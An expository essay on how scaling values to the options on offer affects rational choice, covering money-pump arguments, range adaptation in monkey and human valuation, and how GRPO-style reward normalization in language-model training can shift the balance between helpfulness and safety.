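The other argument is that someone could exploit Jason with a money pump, a series of offers that leads a person to pay for something they could have kept for free. The usual targets are people whose preferences go round in a circle, as Jason's two-way choices do. MacAskill and colleagues doubt the force of money-pump arguments. They cite Arif Ahmed's "Exploiting Cyclic Preference" (2017) as a compelling argument that agents with cyclic preferences across choice situations are not vulnerable to money pumps.

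The simplest money pump is easy to avoid. Suppose Jason has provisionally hired A. A recruiter offers to replace A with C, then C with B, and then B with A for a small fee. If Jason considers each offer in isolation, he accepts all three and ends up paying for the applicant he started with. But if he knows all three offers in advance, he can see that accepting B will lead him to pay for A. He prefers C to paying for A, so he keeps C.

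Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version, but describes another that it doesn't defeat. In Jason's case, the recruiter would make up to three offers, stopping as soon as Jason accepts one:

1. Pay a small fee to make A's appointment final.
2. Replace A with B.
3. Replace A with C.

Jason reasons backwards from the last offer, which he would accept because he prefers C to A. When the recruiter offers B, Jason would therefore really be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. So at the start he is choosing between B and paying to keep A, and he pays. He could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, and he knew this from the beginning.

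Earlier money pumps with foresight relied on the assumption that an agent would keep trusting its own rationality even after acting irrationally, a weakness that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) discuss in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The version with three offers doesn't need this assumption, because the rational move at every stage is to accept, and accepting ends the sequence.

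Jason could try to avoid losing money by resolving to refuse every offer. Gustafsson replies that Jason will still prefer C to A when the last offer comes, and that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference. If Jason instead changes his preferences so that he no longer prefers C to A, he keeps his money but gives up the preferences he was trying to defend. Gustafsson assumes that whether someone's preferences are rational can't depend on which situations they happen to meet, so one possible money pump is enough to show that the preferences are irrational, even if such offers are unlikely.

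Whether this money pump works on an agent with a menu-based scale depends on what the agent counts as its menu. It works if Jason compares only the two results he expects from accepting and from refusing, but fails if he scores the applicants against everyone he could still hire. In that case, when the recruiter offers B, Jason could still hire any of the three applicants, and on that menu C beats B. He therefore refuses B, waits for C, and pays nothing.

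But a different money pump works on an agent of this second kind, even though its preferences never form a cycle on any one menu. Suppose the assistant has booked the contractor and can publish the files today. Tomorrow it will lose the option to publish and get a free chance to move the work in-house. Under min-max normalization it will take that chance, because a privacy point will then be worth 2.5 hours. Today a point is worth only 0.23 hours, so the assistant prefers the contractor. Because it foresees that it will cancel the booking tomorrow, it would give up six minutes of the user's time to make the booking final today. It could keep the contractor without losing that time by turning down tomorrow's offer.

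The assistant loses those six minutes because it recalculates its scale when publishing is no longer available. An agent can avoid this by setting its scale once, over all the plans available at the start, and keeping it. It then maximizes a single function throughout the sequence, so no money pump works on it there. This agent violates Gustafsson's assumption that what it is rational to do at any stage doesn't depend on options that are no longer reachable. But the agent can reply that the scale it set at the start is part of its preferences, so it isn't overriding them.

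Such an agent may still choose differently between the same two options in another sequence. That difference can't support a money-pump argument, which has to work within one sequence that the agent knows in advance. If someone unexpectedly adds an option halfway through, the agent may recalculate and pay to undo an earlier choice. Gustafsson wouldn't count this as proof of irrationality, since the exploiter knew something that the agent didn't.

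## What human valuation shows about adapting to the range on offer

An agent that resets its scale whenever its options change can end up paying for nothing, yet human and animal brains do something that looks very similar. Brains and learners tend to rescale value to the spread of rewards on offer, which neuroscientists call range adaptation. If brains evolved this way because it leads to good choices, that would be some reason to build an AI the same way. Range adaptation also matters for any AI that learns what people value by watching them choose, because their choices will partly reflect the options they had.

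### Neurons with a limited firing range

Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eye sockets. In a typical experiment, a monkey chooses between two juices in varying amounts, and its choices show how much it values one relative to the other. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) describes a session in which one drop of the monkey's preferred juice was worth 4.1 drops of the other. The researchers also record single neurons, some of which fire faster as the offer of one particular juice becomes more valuable.

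In 2009 the neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa found that these neurons respond less to each unit of value when the range of values is wide. Suppose a neuron's firing rate rises from its resting level to its maximum as the offer of apple juice goes from 0 to 2 drops. If offers later run from 0 to 10 drops, the same rise covers all 10 drops, so each drop increases the firing rate by a fifth as much. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, report that full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials.

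Later recordings from two monkeys showed that the adaptation can be incomplete. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, changed the range of juice values between two blocks of trials and found that neurons adjusted only partly to both the highest and the lowest value on offer. Cox and Kable (2014), in *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, scanned people choosing between a fixed payment now and a varying payment later. When the later payments covered a wider range of value, the brain's value signals changed as range adaptation predicts.

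The usual explanation is efficient coding, an idea that goes back to Horace Barlow's 1961 work on the senses. A neuron's firing rate is limited and noisy. Suppose it can reach 50 spikes a second and varies randomly by about 5. If the neuron spreads that range over values from 0 to 100, its responses to two offers 4 units apart differ by only 2 spikes a second, which the noise easily hides. If the available offers run only from 0 to 10 and the neuron adapts to that range, the same two offers differ by 20 spikes a second. Adapting therefore helps a neuron distinguish nearby values in any setting, because on a fixed scale most of its firing range would go unused most of the time.

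### Why the monkeys' exchange rate stays the same

This explanation raises a puzzle, because each group of neurons adapts to the range of its own juice. Rustichini and colleagues give an example with offers of 0 to 2 drops of juice A and 0 to 5 drops of juice B. One drop of A makes the A neurons fire at half of their range, and 2.5 drops of B do the same to the B neurons. If the monkey compared the two firing rates directly, it would treat one drop of A as worth 2.5 drops of B. If the offers of B then went up to 10 drops, one drop of A would be worth 5 drops of B. Comparing the rates this way is min-max normalization, and it would make the monkey's tastes as easy to shift as those of the assistant that valued privacy less once it could publish the user's files.

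Rustichini and colleagues tested whether this happens. Over 220 sessions with two monkeys, they halved or doubled the range of one juice partway through. A monkey that compared raw firing rates would have changed its exchange rate by a factor of two. The average ratio between the exchange rates in the two halves was 1.006, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

So the neurons rescale, but something later in the decision process undoes the effect. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that the brain adjusts the strength of the connections leading out of these neurons to match each juice's range. A voltmeter works in much the same way. Switching it from the 100-volt range to the 10-volt range makes the needle move ten times as far for each volt, but the electrician reads it against a different scale, so the measured voltage stays the same.

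Adapting to the range lets a monkey keep the same preferences and make fewer mistakes in acting on them, because noise enters after the brain rescales values and before it scales them back. Rustichini and colleagues prove that if neurons respond in proportion to value, adapting to the range gives the animal the highest expected payoff, even when a later stage removes the adaptation's effect on the exchange rate between goods.

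Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that, in the same part of the brain, neurons tracking the value of apple juice respond the same way whether the alternative is grape juice or water. They call this menu invariance. The neurons adapt to the range of offers over many trials, not to the alternative in the current one. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that choices based on such values cannot go round in a circle the way Jason's choices among job applicants did. They also describe a study in which people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made circular choices between foods significantly more often than other people.

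This evidence gives little support for letting an AI's exchange rates between values change with the available options. It suggests that an AI could instead rescale each value freely to gain precision, as long as it converts back to a common scale before trading one value against another. An AI may not need to rescale at all, since a computer can store both very large and very small numbers with little loss of accuracy.

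But results from two monkeys choosing between familiar juices can't establish that exchange rates are always stable, and value can adapt in other ways. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* found that the monkeys' utility curves, which describe how much they value different amounts of a reward, shifted with the rewards on offer. A stable exchange rate is also much harder to find in people who have to learn what their options are worth.

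### Learning well and then choosing badly

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, asked 60 people to learn the values of eight abstract symbols by trial and error. The symbols always appeared in the same four pairs. People could win €1 in one pair and 10 cents in another, and they could lose those amounts in the other two. In the winning pairs, the better symbol paid out 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. In the losing pairs, the better symbol lost money 25% of the time and the worse one 75%. People then chose between symbols from different pairs, without seeing the results.

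They often got these choices wrong. The better symbol in the 10-cent pair was worth 7.5 cents on average, and people chose it in 71% of the test choices where it appeared. The worse symbol in the €1 pair was worth 25 cents, but people chose it in only 41% of the test choices where it appeared. They also tended to prefer the better symbol in the 10-cent losing pair, which could never win them money, to the worse symbol in the 10-cent winning pair, which could never lose them any.

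Bavard and colleagues found that a mixture of two kinds of learning explains these choices best. One kind records the actual amount of money. The other records how good the outcome was for its pair, with 1 for the better outcome and 0 for the worse, so that winning 10 cents counts as much as winning €1, and so does avoiding a loss. If ω is the share of the relative part, the learner treats each outcome as worth

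ω × (relative reward) + (1 − ω) × (actual reward in euros)

In the test phase, ω averaged 0.5. The table shows what five of the symbols are worth to a learner with that ω.

| Symbol | Actual average | Learned value with ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the €1 winning pair | 75 cents | 0.75 |
| Better of the 10-cent winning pair | 7.5 cents | 0.41 |
| Better of the 10-cent losing pair | −2.5 cents | 0.36 |
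| Worse of the €1 winning pair | 25 cents | 0.25 |
| Worse of the 10-cent winning pair | 2.5 cents | 0.14 |

The learned values reproduce both mistakes. The first takes little relative learning, because the better 10-cent symbol has a higher value than the worse €1 symbol once ω exceeds about 0.26.

Relative learning helps people while the pairs stay fixed. The two symbols differ by 50 cents on average in the €1 winning pair, but by only 5 cents in the 10-cent pair. A learner who records actual amounts and chooses somewhat at random can easily miss the smaller difference. On the relative scale, the difference is the same in both pairs. People with a higher ω did better in the 10-cent pairs during learning and worse in the final test. ω accounted for 42% of the variation in test performance, but only 19% of the variation in performance on the 10-cent pairs.

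People seem to learn relative values more as they come to understand the task, which suggests that their mistakes don't come from inattention. Relative learning serves them well until someone rearranges the options. People relied more on relative values in the second half of the learning phase than in the first. The average ω during learning was 0.29 in a version that showed people only the result of the symbol they chose, and 0.52 in a version that, on half of the trials, also showed them what the other symbol would have paid. People who had noticed that the symbols came in fixed pairs also tended to have a higher ω.

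Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Stefano Palminteri found the same reversal in a much larger experiment, published in 2021. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes and reanalyses it. The experiment split 800 participants evenly between eight versions of a task in which some pairs of symbols paid 10 points or nothing and others paid 1 point or nothing. In the most telling test, people chose between a symbol with a 25% chance of 10 points and a symbol with a 75% chance of 1 point. The first is worth more than three times as much on average, but people chose it only 42% of the time. The habit doesn't seem peculiar to one culture. A study in eleven countries found range adaptation strikingly consistent, whereas attitudes to risk varied, according to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

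### Rats, humans and the choice of zero

Rats show the same habit as humans. In *Reference Point-Dependent Reinforcement Learning in Humans and Rats*, Ferguson, Soukupova and colleagues (2026) gave both species closely matched tasks, rewarding humans with money and rats with food. According to Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Humans and Rats*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, both species learned about images A and B, then C and D, and later chose between B and C. B had been the worse image in a high-reward pair, and C the better image in a low-reward pair. Both species preferred C, even when B had paid out more often.

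The model that best explained these choices measures each outcome relative to the average reward in its context. This shifts the zero point of the scale but leaves the unit unchanged. The shift makes no difference within a pair, but it matters when options from different pairs are compared, because their values are measured from different zero points.

Suppose someone used two search tools in their old job. Tool A found the right document 90% of the time and tool B 70%. In their new job, tool C finds it 50% of the time and tool D 30%. The tools averaged 80% in the old job and average 40% in the new one, so B was 10 points below average and C is 10 points above. Someone who remembers only these differences will prefer C to B and find the right document 50% of the time instead of 70%.

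So people may misjudge options across contexts because they have changed the unit, the zero point, or both. It takes both changes to explain the experiment with euros and cents. A shift in the zero point explains why people liked a symbol that could only lose them money, and a change of unit explains why 10 cents came to count for nearly as much as €1.

### Dividing by the range or by the total

Researchers also disagree about how the unit changes. Many have assumed that the brain uses divisive normalization, which divides each reward by the sum of the rewards on offer. Leicht proposed the same formula for sharing a fixed number of points among the options. Range normalization is instead min-max normalization with the lowest reward set to 0.

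In most earlier experiments, the two rules predicted nearly the same choices. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) reports several versions of a task designed to distinguish them, with 500 participants in total. In the main version, people learned about symbols in sets of two or three, with average payoffs between 14 and 86 points. Adding a middle option to a set increases the total but not the range. The table gives the value each rule assigns to five of the symbols.

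| Symbol's average payoff | Other symbols in its set | Range normalization | Divisive normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 14, 32 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 14, 86 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 86 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 86 | 14, 50 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Bavard and Palminteri found that range normalization predicted people's choices in the final test much better than either divisive normalization or learning the actual points. For example, people chose the 50-point symbol less often if it had been the middle of three than if it had been the best in its set. Divisive normalization predicts that people will like the best symbol in a set of three much less than an equally good symbol in a set of two, but the best symbols in sets of three were, if anything, slightly more popular.

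But range normalization doesn't fit perfectly. People chose the 86-point symbols somewhat more often than the best 50-point ones, so they hadn't completely forgotten the actual amounts. They also treated the middle symbols as hardly better than the worst ones. To fit this second result, Bavard and Palminteri had to raise the normalized value to a power that averaged about 3. A symbol halfway between the best and the worst then has a value of about an eighth instead of a half.

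The researchers suspected that people valued the middle symbols so little because they almost never chose them. In a further experiment, they made the best symbol in some sets unavailable on half or three quarters of the trials, which forced people to choose between the other two. People then valued the middle symbol much more, although its payoff and its set were the same as before.

### The satisfaction of picking the best option

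Molinaro and Collins think this behaviour may have little to do with ranges. They imagine someone who orders chocolate ice cream, believing that the only other flavour is vanilla, and then finds out that the cart also has pistachio, which they like even more. The chocolate is now less satisfying. This could be because the wider range has made chocolate look worse, or because the person wanted the best ice cream available and didn't get it.

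In their model, people learn from a mixture of the actual reward and a success signal, which is 1 if the option was the best available and 0 otherwise. For two options with fixed outcomes, this is hard to tell apart from range normalization, because the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0 under both. With three options, the middle one also gets a success signal of 0, which would explain why people treat it as hardly better than the worst.

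Molinaro and Collins tested the two accounts with a new experiment on 50 people. They used two sets of three symbols, and the symbols in each set paid an average of 14, 50 and 86 points. People saw each full set 20 times. They also saw the first set's middle symbol 20 times paired with the worst symbol in its set, and the second set's middle symbol 20 times paired with the best in its set. The first middle symbol was therefore the best available option half the times it appeared, while the second never was. Both had the same average payoff and came from sets with the same range, so range normalization over each set predicts that people will value them equally.

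When the two middle symbols appeared together in the final test, people chose the first one 76% of the time. They also estimated its average payoff at about 56 points and the second's at about 39, though both actually averaged 50.

A defender of range normalization could reply that people treated each pair as a separate context, which would put the first middle symbol at the top of its range and the second at the bottom. To make this less likely, Molinaro and Collins ran another version in which the missing symbol and its payoff stayed on the screen but people couldn't select it. The result was the same. This doesn't completely rule out the reply, since people may pay little attention to a symbol they can't select.

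The earlier data are more mixed. In the experiment with 800 people, the success model best described about 34% of participants and range normalization about 19%, while simpler or hybrid models fitted the rest. In the experiment with euros and cents, range normalization was slightly ahead, at 52% to 45%. Different people may well value options in different ways.

### Trade-offs between different attributes

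These learning experiments involve only one kind of reward. A choice between hours and privacy involves two, and it isn't obvious how a wider range in one should affect its weight. A large difference in privacy between the options might draw attention to privacy, so that each point counts for more, or it might make small differences look trivial, so that each point counts for less. Economists have modeled both effects, and call the first focusing and the second relative thinking.

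In the example of the user's files, whether in-house processing wins depends on whether a wider range makes each unit more or less important. Adding the option to publish the files widened the range for privacy from 4 points to 44 and left the range for hours at 10. Suppose an hour and a privacy point would count equally if their ranges were equal, and that the importance of a unit is either proportional or inversely proportional to the square root of its range. In-house processing wins whenever a privacy point is worth more than one hour.

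| How a unit's importance depends on its range | Hours per privacy point before publishing is possible | Hours per privacy point afterwards | Change in choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with the square root (focusing) | 0.63 | 2.10 | From contractor to in-house |
| Shrinks with the square root (relative thinking) | 1.58 | 0.48 | From in-house to contractor |
| Shrinks in proportion (min-max) | 2.50 | 0.23 | From in-house to contractor |

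Focusing and relative thinking lead to opposite reversals. Min-max normalization is an extreme form of relative thinking, in which every value's full range counts the same, however wide it is. In the milder form, a wider range still makes privacy as a whole count for more, because the importance of each point shrinks more slowly than the range grows.

This is a problem for anyone who defends a menu-based scale by arguing that people use one too. They would need to show that people's trade-offs shift in the direction normalization requires, and by about the right amount. The monkeys' trade-offs between juices didn't shift in either direction. But those monkeys made hundreds of choices between juices they could taste, and someone comparing unfamiliar services on price and privacy has much less to keep their trade-offs steady.

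The way a question is asked can also make people's trade-offs appear to shift. As Monat warned, people adjust their stated weights too little when a range changes. A user who says that time and privacy are equally important may well say so again after learning that the assistant could publish the files. An assistant that applied equal weights to the min-max scale both times would conclude that the user now cares less about each privacy point, even though the user has only repeated a statement that didn't refer to a range. It would be safer to ask the user how many hours they would give up to stop the contractor from seeing the files.

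### What an AI should correct for

An AI that learns values from choices has to decide which of these effects reflect the person's values and which are mistakes. The effects in the learning experiments look like clear mistakes. In Bavard and Palminteri's study, points were worth money, and participants knew that their choices in the final test counted towards their pay. Someone who chose the symbol with fewer points earned less, though they had not been asked to care about anything else and had no evident reason to.

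Other evidence also suggests that people use relative valuation as a method and don't want it for its own sake. Bavard and Palminteri describe an experiment in which people moved towards actual values as they learned that this brought better rewards. In another, people relied less on relative values when they paid attention to the outcomes instead of their own feelings. People still used relative valuation to some extent in both experiments, so they may be unable to stop even when it leaves them worse off.

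If Molinaro and Collins are right, however, people get some satisfaction from having picked the best option available, and that satisfaction is presumably worth something. An assistant choosing ice cream for a user could reasonably take into account that the user will enjoy chocolate less if they can see the pistachio. But this satisfaction depends on whether chocolate is the best flavour available at the time. If the user learned to like chocolate at a cart that otherwise sold only vanilla, the assistant has no reason to count that extra satisfaction when choosing at a shop that also sells pistachio.

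Asking people how good their options are won't remove the distortion. Bavard and Palminteri's participants rated each symbol from 0 to 100, and the ratings showed the same pattern as their choices. The researchers used the ratings to predict how often people would choose each symbol, and the predicted rates matched the actual ones almost perfectly. A user who prefers search tool C to tool B will probably also say sincerely that C is better.

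The assistant could instead tell the user how well each tool works, for example that B finds the right document 70% of the time and C only 50%. If the user then switches to B, their preference for C probably came from the tools they had used alongside each one. If they still want C, they may care about something the figures don't measure, such as speed. Either way, the assistant learns what the user endorses once they know the facts, without needing to know how their brain rescales value.

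When the assistant can't ask, it needs a record of which options the person had when they formed the preference, and a theory of how those options affected them. For the search tools, a theory based on averages is enough. The assistant adds the new job's 40% average back to C and the old job's 80% average back to B, and gets 50% and 70%. With the wrong theory, the correction can fail. If an AI saw how people rated the two middle symbols in Molinaro and Collins's experiment and corrected for the range of each set, the 17-point gap would remain, because the ranges were the same. The AI would then conclude that people really value one 50-point symbol more than the other.

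An AI could also correct too much. The party guest who won't take the only apple is also responding to the available options, and an assistant that treated that response as noise would take the apple. Both the guest and the user with the search tools reverse their choices when the options change, but unlike the user, the guest would still leave the apple after being told exactly what is on the tray and why they hesitated.

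## How language models are already scaled by the options they see

Language models also learn from rewards whose scale depends on the surrounding options. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), judges each answer against other answers that the model gave to the same prompt. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often between 4 and 16.
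2. A program or a trained reward model gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

The result of the third step is called the advantage:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean r) / (standard deviation of r)

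GRPO applies variance normalization separately to each prompt, treating the sampled answers as the available options. The model samples these answers from its own current behaviour, so an answer it would almost never give will rarely affect the scale. This makes GRPO's method a form of likely-outcome scaling.

With a single reward, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much the model learns from each prompt, but not which answer in a group does best. Rewards of 0.90 and 0.91 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1, even if the 0.01 difference is an accident of the scoring. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

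With groups of two, only which answer wins matters, and the size of the difference has no effect. An answer's average gain then depends on how often it beats another answer the model might have given. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that this method combines preferences differently from standard methods, which multiply an answer's original probability by an exponential function of its reward.

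### When there are several rewards

Developers usually want more than one thing from an answer, such as correctness and brevity. The simplest approach is to add up each answer's rewards and apply GRPO to the totals. Within a group, this is fixed scaling, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change the exchange rate between the rewards. One point of correctness always trades for one point of brevity, but that rate comes from the units the rewards happened to use.

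Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) found in *MO-GRPO* that the reward with the largest variance can dominate the others. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage correlates 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. In one experiment, they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. It rewrote a sentence about technology in simpler English, which got a readability score of 0.99.

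Their solution is to normalize each reward separately within the group and then add the results. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly the same method for a different reason, which is that normalizing the total discards information. Suppose two answers each take two pass-or-fail tests, with a reward for each test. If one answer passes both tests and the other passes neither, GRPO gives them advantages of 0.71 and −0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better answer passes only one test. Separate normalization gives 1.41 and −1.41 in the first case and 0.71 and −0.71 in the second. GDPO also rescales the sums across the whole training batch so they don't grow as developers add rewards.

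The table shows some of the gains. The translation result comes from Ichihara and colleagues and the others from Liu and colleagues.

| Task and model | Measure | Total normalized (GRPO) | Each reward normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese, Llama 3B | Win rate against the untrained model | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Average accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
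| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Answers over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |

The translation gain is the most impressive, because the judge was a separate language model whose verdicts were not used in training. The mathematics gain is less impressive than it looks. Before training, the model was already 29.8% accurate, but 91.5% of its answers were too long. GRPO shortened the answers but made them less accurate, while GDPO shortened them slightly more with almost no loss of accuracy.

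Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-GRPO*, normalize each reward separately for image generators too. Developers do this for much the same reason that philosophers normalize moral theories, and it has the same side effect of making how much one reward counts against another depend on the answers in the group.

### A full point of safety for a hundredth of a point of helpfulness

Suppose a model writes four answers to a prompt, and a developer scores them for helpfulness and safety with equal weights.

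| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Raw total | Helpfulness, normalized | Safety, normalized | Normalized total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.90 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.90 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The raw totals favour the safe answers by 0.99. After separate normalization, all four answers tie, so the model learns nothing from this prompt. The standard deviation is 0.005 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, which means that a gain of 0.01 in helpfulness cancels the loss of a full point of safety. If the developer had given helpfulness even slightly more weight, training would have favoured the unsafe answers. (In practice, programs add a tiny constant to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which tips this tie very slightly towards safety.)

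Now suppose the model writes a fifth answer that scores 0.40 on helpfulness and 0 on safety. This answer is dominated, but it increases the standard deviation of helpfulness about fortyfold and barely changes that of safety. A point of safety is now worth 0.41 points of helpfulness instead of 0.01, and the safe answers beat answers 2 and 4 by about 2 units. So whether the model learns to prefer safe answers on this prompt depends on whether it also happened to write a bad one.

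Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, describe a milder version of this in real training. They rewarded a model for accuracy, format and length when it called software tools. Among answers that earned any credit for accuracy, the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76. When every answer in a group earned some, GDPO still stretched these small differences to the same spread as any other reward. They suggest, but haven't tested, that this wastes some of the training on noise.

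One way to avoid the problem is to calculate each standard deviation over the whole batch, which includes answers to many prompts. If helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the batch and safety 0.5, the safe answers in the table win by 1.95 units. Like the Broad accounts of moral uncertainty, this method uses a broader reference set, so one odd group of answers can no longer determine how the values are weighed for its own prompt. The method may have drawbacks, though. In a test by Olaleye and colleagues with two rewards, it reached a slightly lower training reward than GDPO, although they ran it only three times.

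As another approach, *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the raw total and changes only its divisor, to stop the largest reward from controlling the size of the update. In its example, the variance of one of three rewards makes up about 91% of the quantity that sets the divisor. Changing the divisor doesn't change the order of the answers within a group, so the safe answers in the table would still win, but any bad exchange rate built into the raw units would also remain.

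### Correlated rewards and separate policies

Normalizing each reward separately can also count the same thing twice. If accuracy and format nearly always rise and fall together, an answer that does well on one gets credit for both. Olaleye and colleagues correct for this by "whitening" the rewards, which removes the correlations between them, before applying the developer's weights.

Their method reached a higher training reward than GDPO, by 3.8% with three rewards and 3.9% with four. On new prompts, the models' accuracy was about the same with three rewards and 0.03 lower with four, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also replaces GDPO's group statistics with batch statistics, so whitening may not explain the higher training reward.

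Whitening can even turn a reward into a penalty. With two rewards that have weights a and b, where a is larger, the effective weight on the other reward becomes negative when their correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1 and 0.3, this threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with these weights, the accuracy and format rewards of the sampled answers had a correlation of about 0.98 near the start of training. This made the effective weights 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format, although the developer had given format a positive weight. The model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format, and its average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

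*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a method meant to avoid combining rewards during training. PRISM trains one version of the model for each reward, and one more to represent answers that fail on any reward. The versions share a single underlying model, each with its own learned prefix. To score each possible next word, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the scores from the reward-specific versions and subtracts a share of the failure version's score. A developer can change the balance between rewards after training by adjusting the weights.

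PRISM had the best overall results on science questions. On one model it scored 62.7, against 45.0 for the next best method, but on another it led by only 0.6 points. When the researchers gave one reward a larger share of the mixture, performance on that reward improved. But each version still learns from advantages normalized within a group, so how strongly it favours one answer over another depends partly on the other answers in its training groups. As a result, giving two versions equal weights doesn't guarantee that a point of helpfulness and a point of safety count equally.

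### How much of this remains in the finished model

GRPO and its successors scale the learning signal during training. The finished model doesn't generate a group of answers and divide their scores by the standard deviation before replying to a user. Adding an option to a request won't trigger this calculation, so the model doesn't have to behave like the assistant that sent files to a contractor because it could also have published them. Any effect comes from the answers sampled during training, and works more like a scale that a designer measured once and then fixed.

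The signal can still affect what the model learns to prefer. Olaleye and colleagues show that, if we treat the standard deviations as constants, GDPO pushes the model to maximize a weighted sum of rewards in which the weight of each reward on each prompt is

developer's weight / standard deviation of that reward on that prompt

For pass-or-fail rewards in groups of four, the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless all the answers get the same result, so these weights hardly vary. They can vary enormously for continuous scores, such as helpfulness in the example. They also change as the model learns. If its answers to a prompt become equally safe, safety no longer affects the calculation for that prompt, and if they become almost equally helpful, tiny differences in helpfulness have a large effect.

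*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) provides direct evidence that normalization can change where training ends up. It studies rewards that depend on the other answers in a group, such as a bonus for differing from them. Its calculations show that dividing by the standard deviation moves the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. In training, a model with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the predicted balance.

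On helpfulness and safety, however, the effect seems small so far. Liang and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with several methods and scored the results for usefulness and harmlessness on three sets of prompts. On one set, GRPO scored 3.03 for usefulness and 3.49 for harmlessness, while GDPO scored 2.95 and 3.44. On the other two, their scores never differed by more than 0.01. This may be because most prompts have answers that are both helpful and safe, so a model that finds them has nothing to trade off. Average scores could hide a difference on the few prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, which is where an exchange rate matters.

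Developers' weights don't always have the intended effect either. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, lowering the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. Brevity was so much easier to learn than correctness that the model learned it even at the lower weights.

Changing the reward itself worked better. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could similarly reward helpfulness only in safe answers. In the example with four answers, the unsafe ones would then score 0 on both rewards, and the safe ones would rank higher under either kind of normalization. According to Olaleye and colleagues, Meta did something similar with its Llama 2 models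 by combining helpfulness and safety scores with a threshold rule instead of a weighted sum. A fixed threshold doesn't change when the model writes a different set of answers, but someone has to decide in advance how safe an answer must be.

### What raters had to compare

The rewards themselves can depend on the available options. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model then learns a score r for each answer, chosen so that the probability of people preferring a to b is close to

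e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If everyone's choices follow this formula with the same scores, the other answers in the data make no difference once there is enough data. Problems arise when raters disagree, or when they judge by different standards and the reward model isn't given the standard each rater used.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward model then ranks answers by a version of the Borda rule, which Jason used to choose among job applicants. Each answer's score is how often, on average, it beats the other answers.

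Suppose half the comparisons ask which answer is more helpful and half ask which is more harmless. A user has asked for something dangerous, and the raters compare a harmful but complete answer with a polite refusal. The table shows how often each would win against the other answers in the data.

| Answers in the data | Harmful answer | Polite refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Only these two | 50% | 50% |
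| Also a clumsy refusal, worse than the polite one on both standards | 50% | 75% |
| Also a sloppy harmful answer, worse than the complete one on both standards | 75% | 50% |

Adding a dominated answer breaks the tie in favor of the answer it resembles, even though no rater has changed their mind about the two original answers. The polite refusal beats the clumsy refusal on both standards, while the harmful answer beats the clumsy refusal only on helpfulness.

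Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the same result another way. In effect, the reward model replaces each rater's value for an answer with its percentile among the alternatives, then averages the percentiles. This removes the problem of comparing different people's units, but also most of the information about how much someone cares. In their example, a chatbot advises students about college, and most of its users are too well off to need a grant for low-income students. If reading about the grant is worth −1 unit to each of 80% of users and 50 units to each of the other 20%, the average gain is 9.2 units. But answers that mention the grant lose 80% of their comparisons with answers that don't, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

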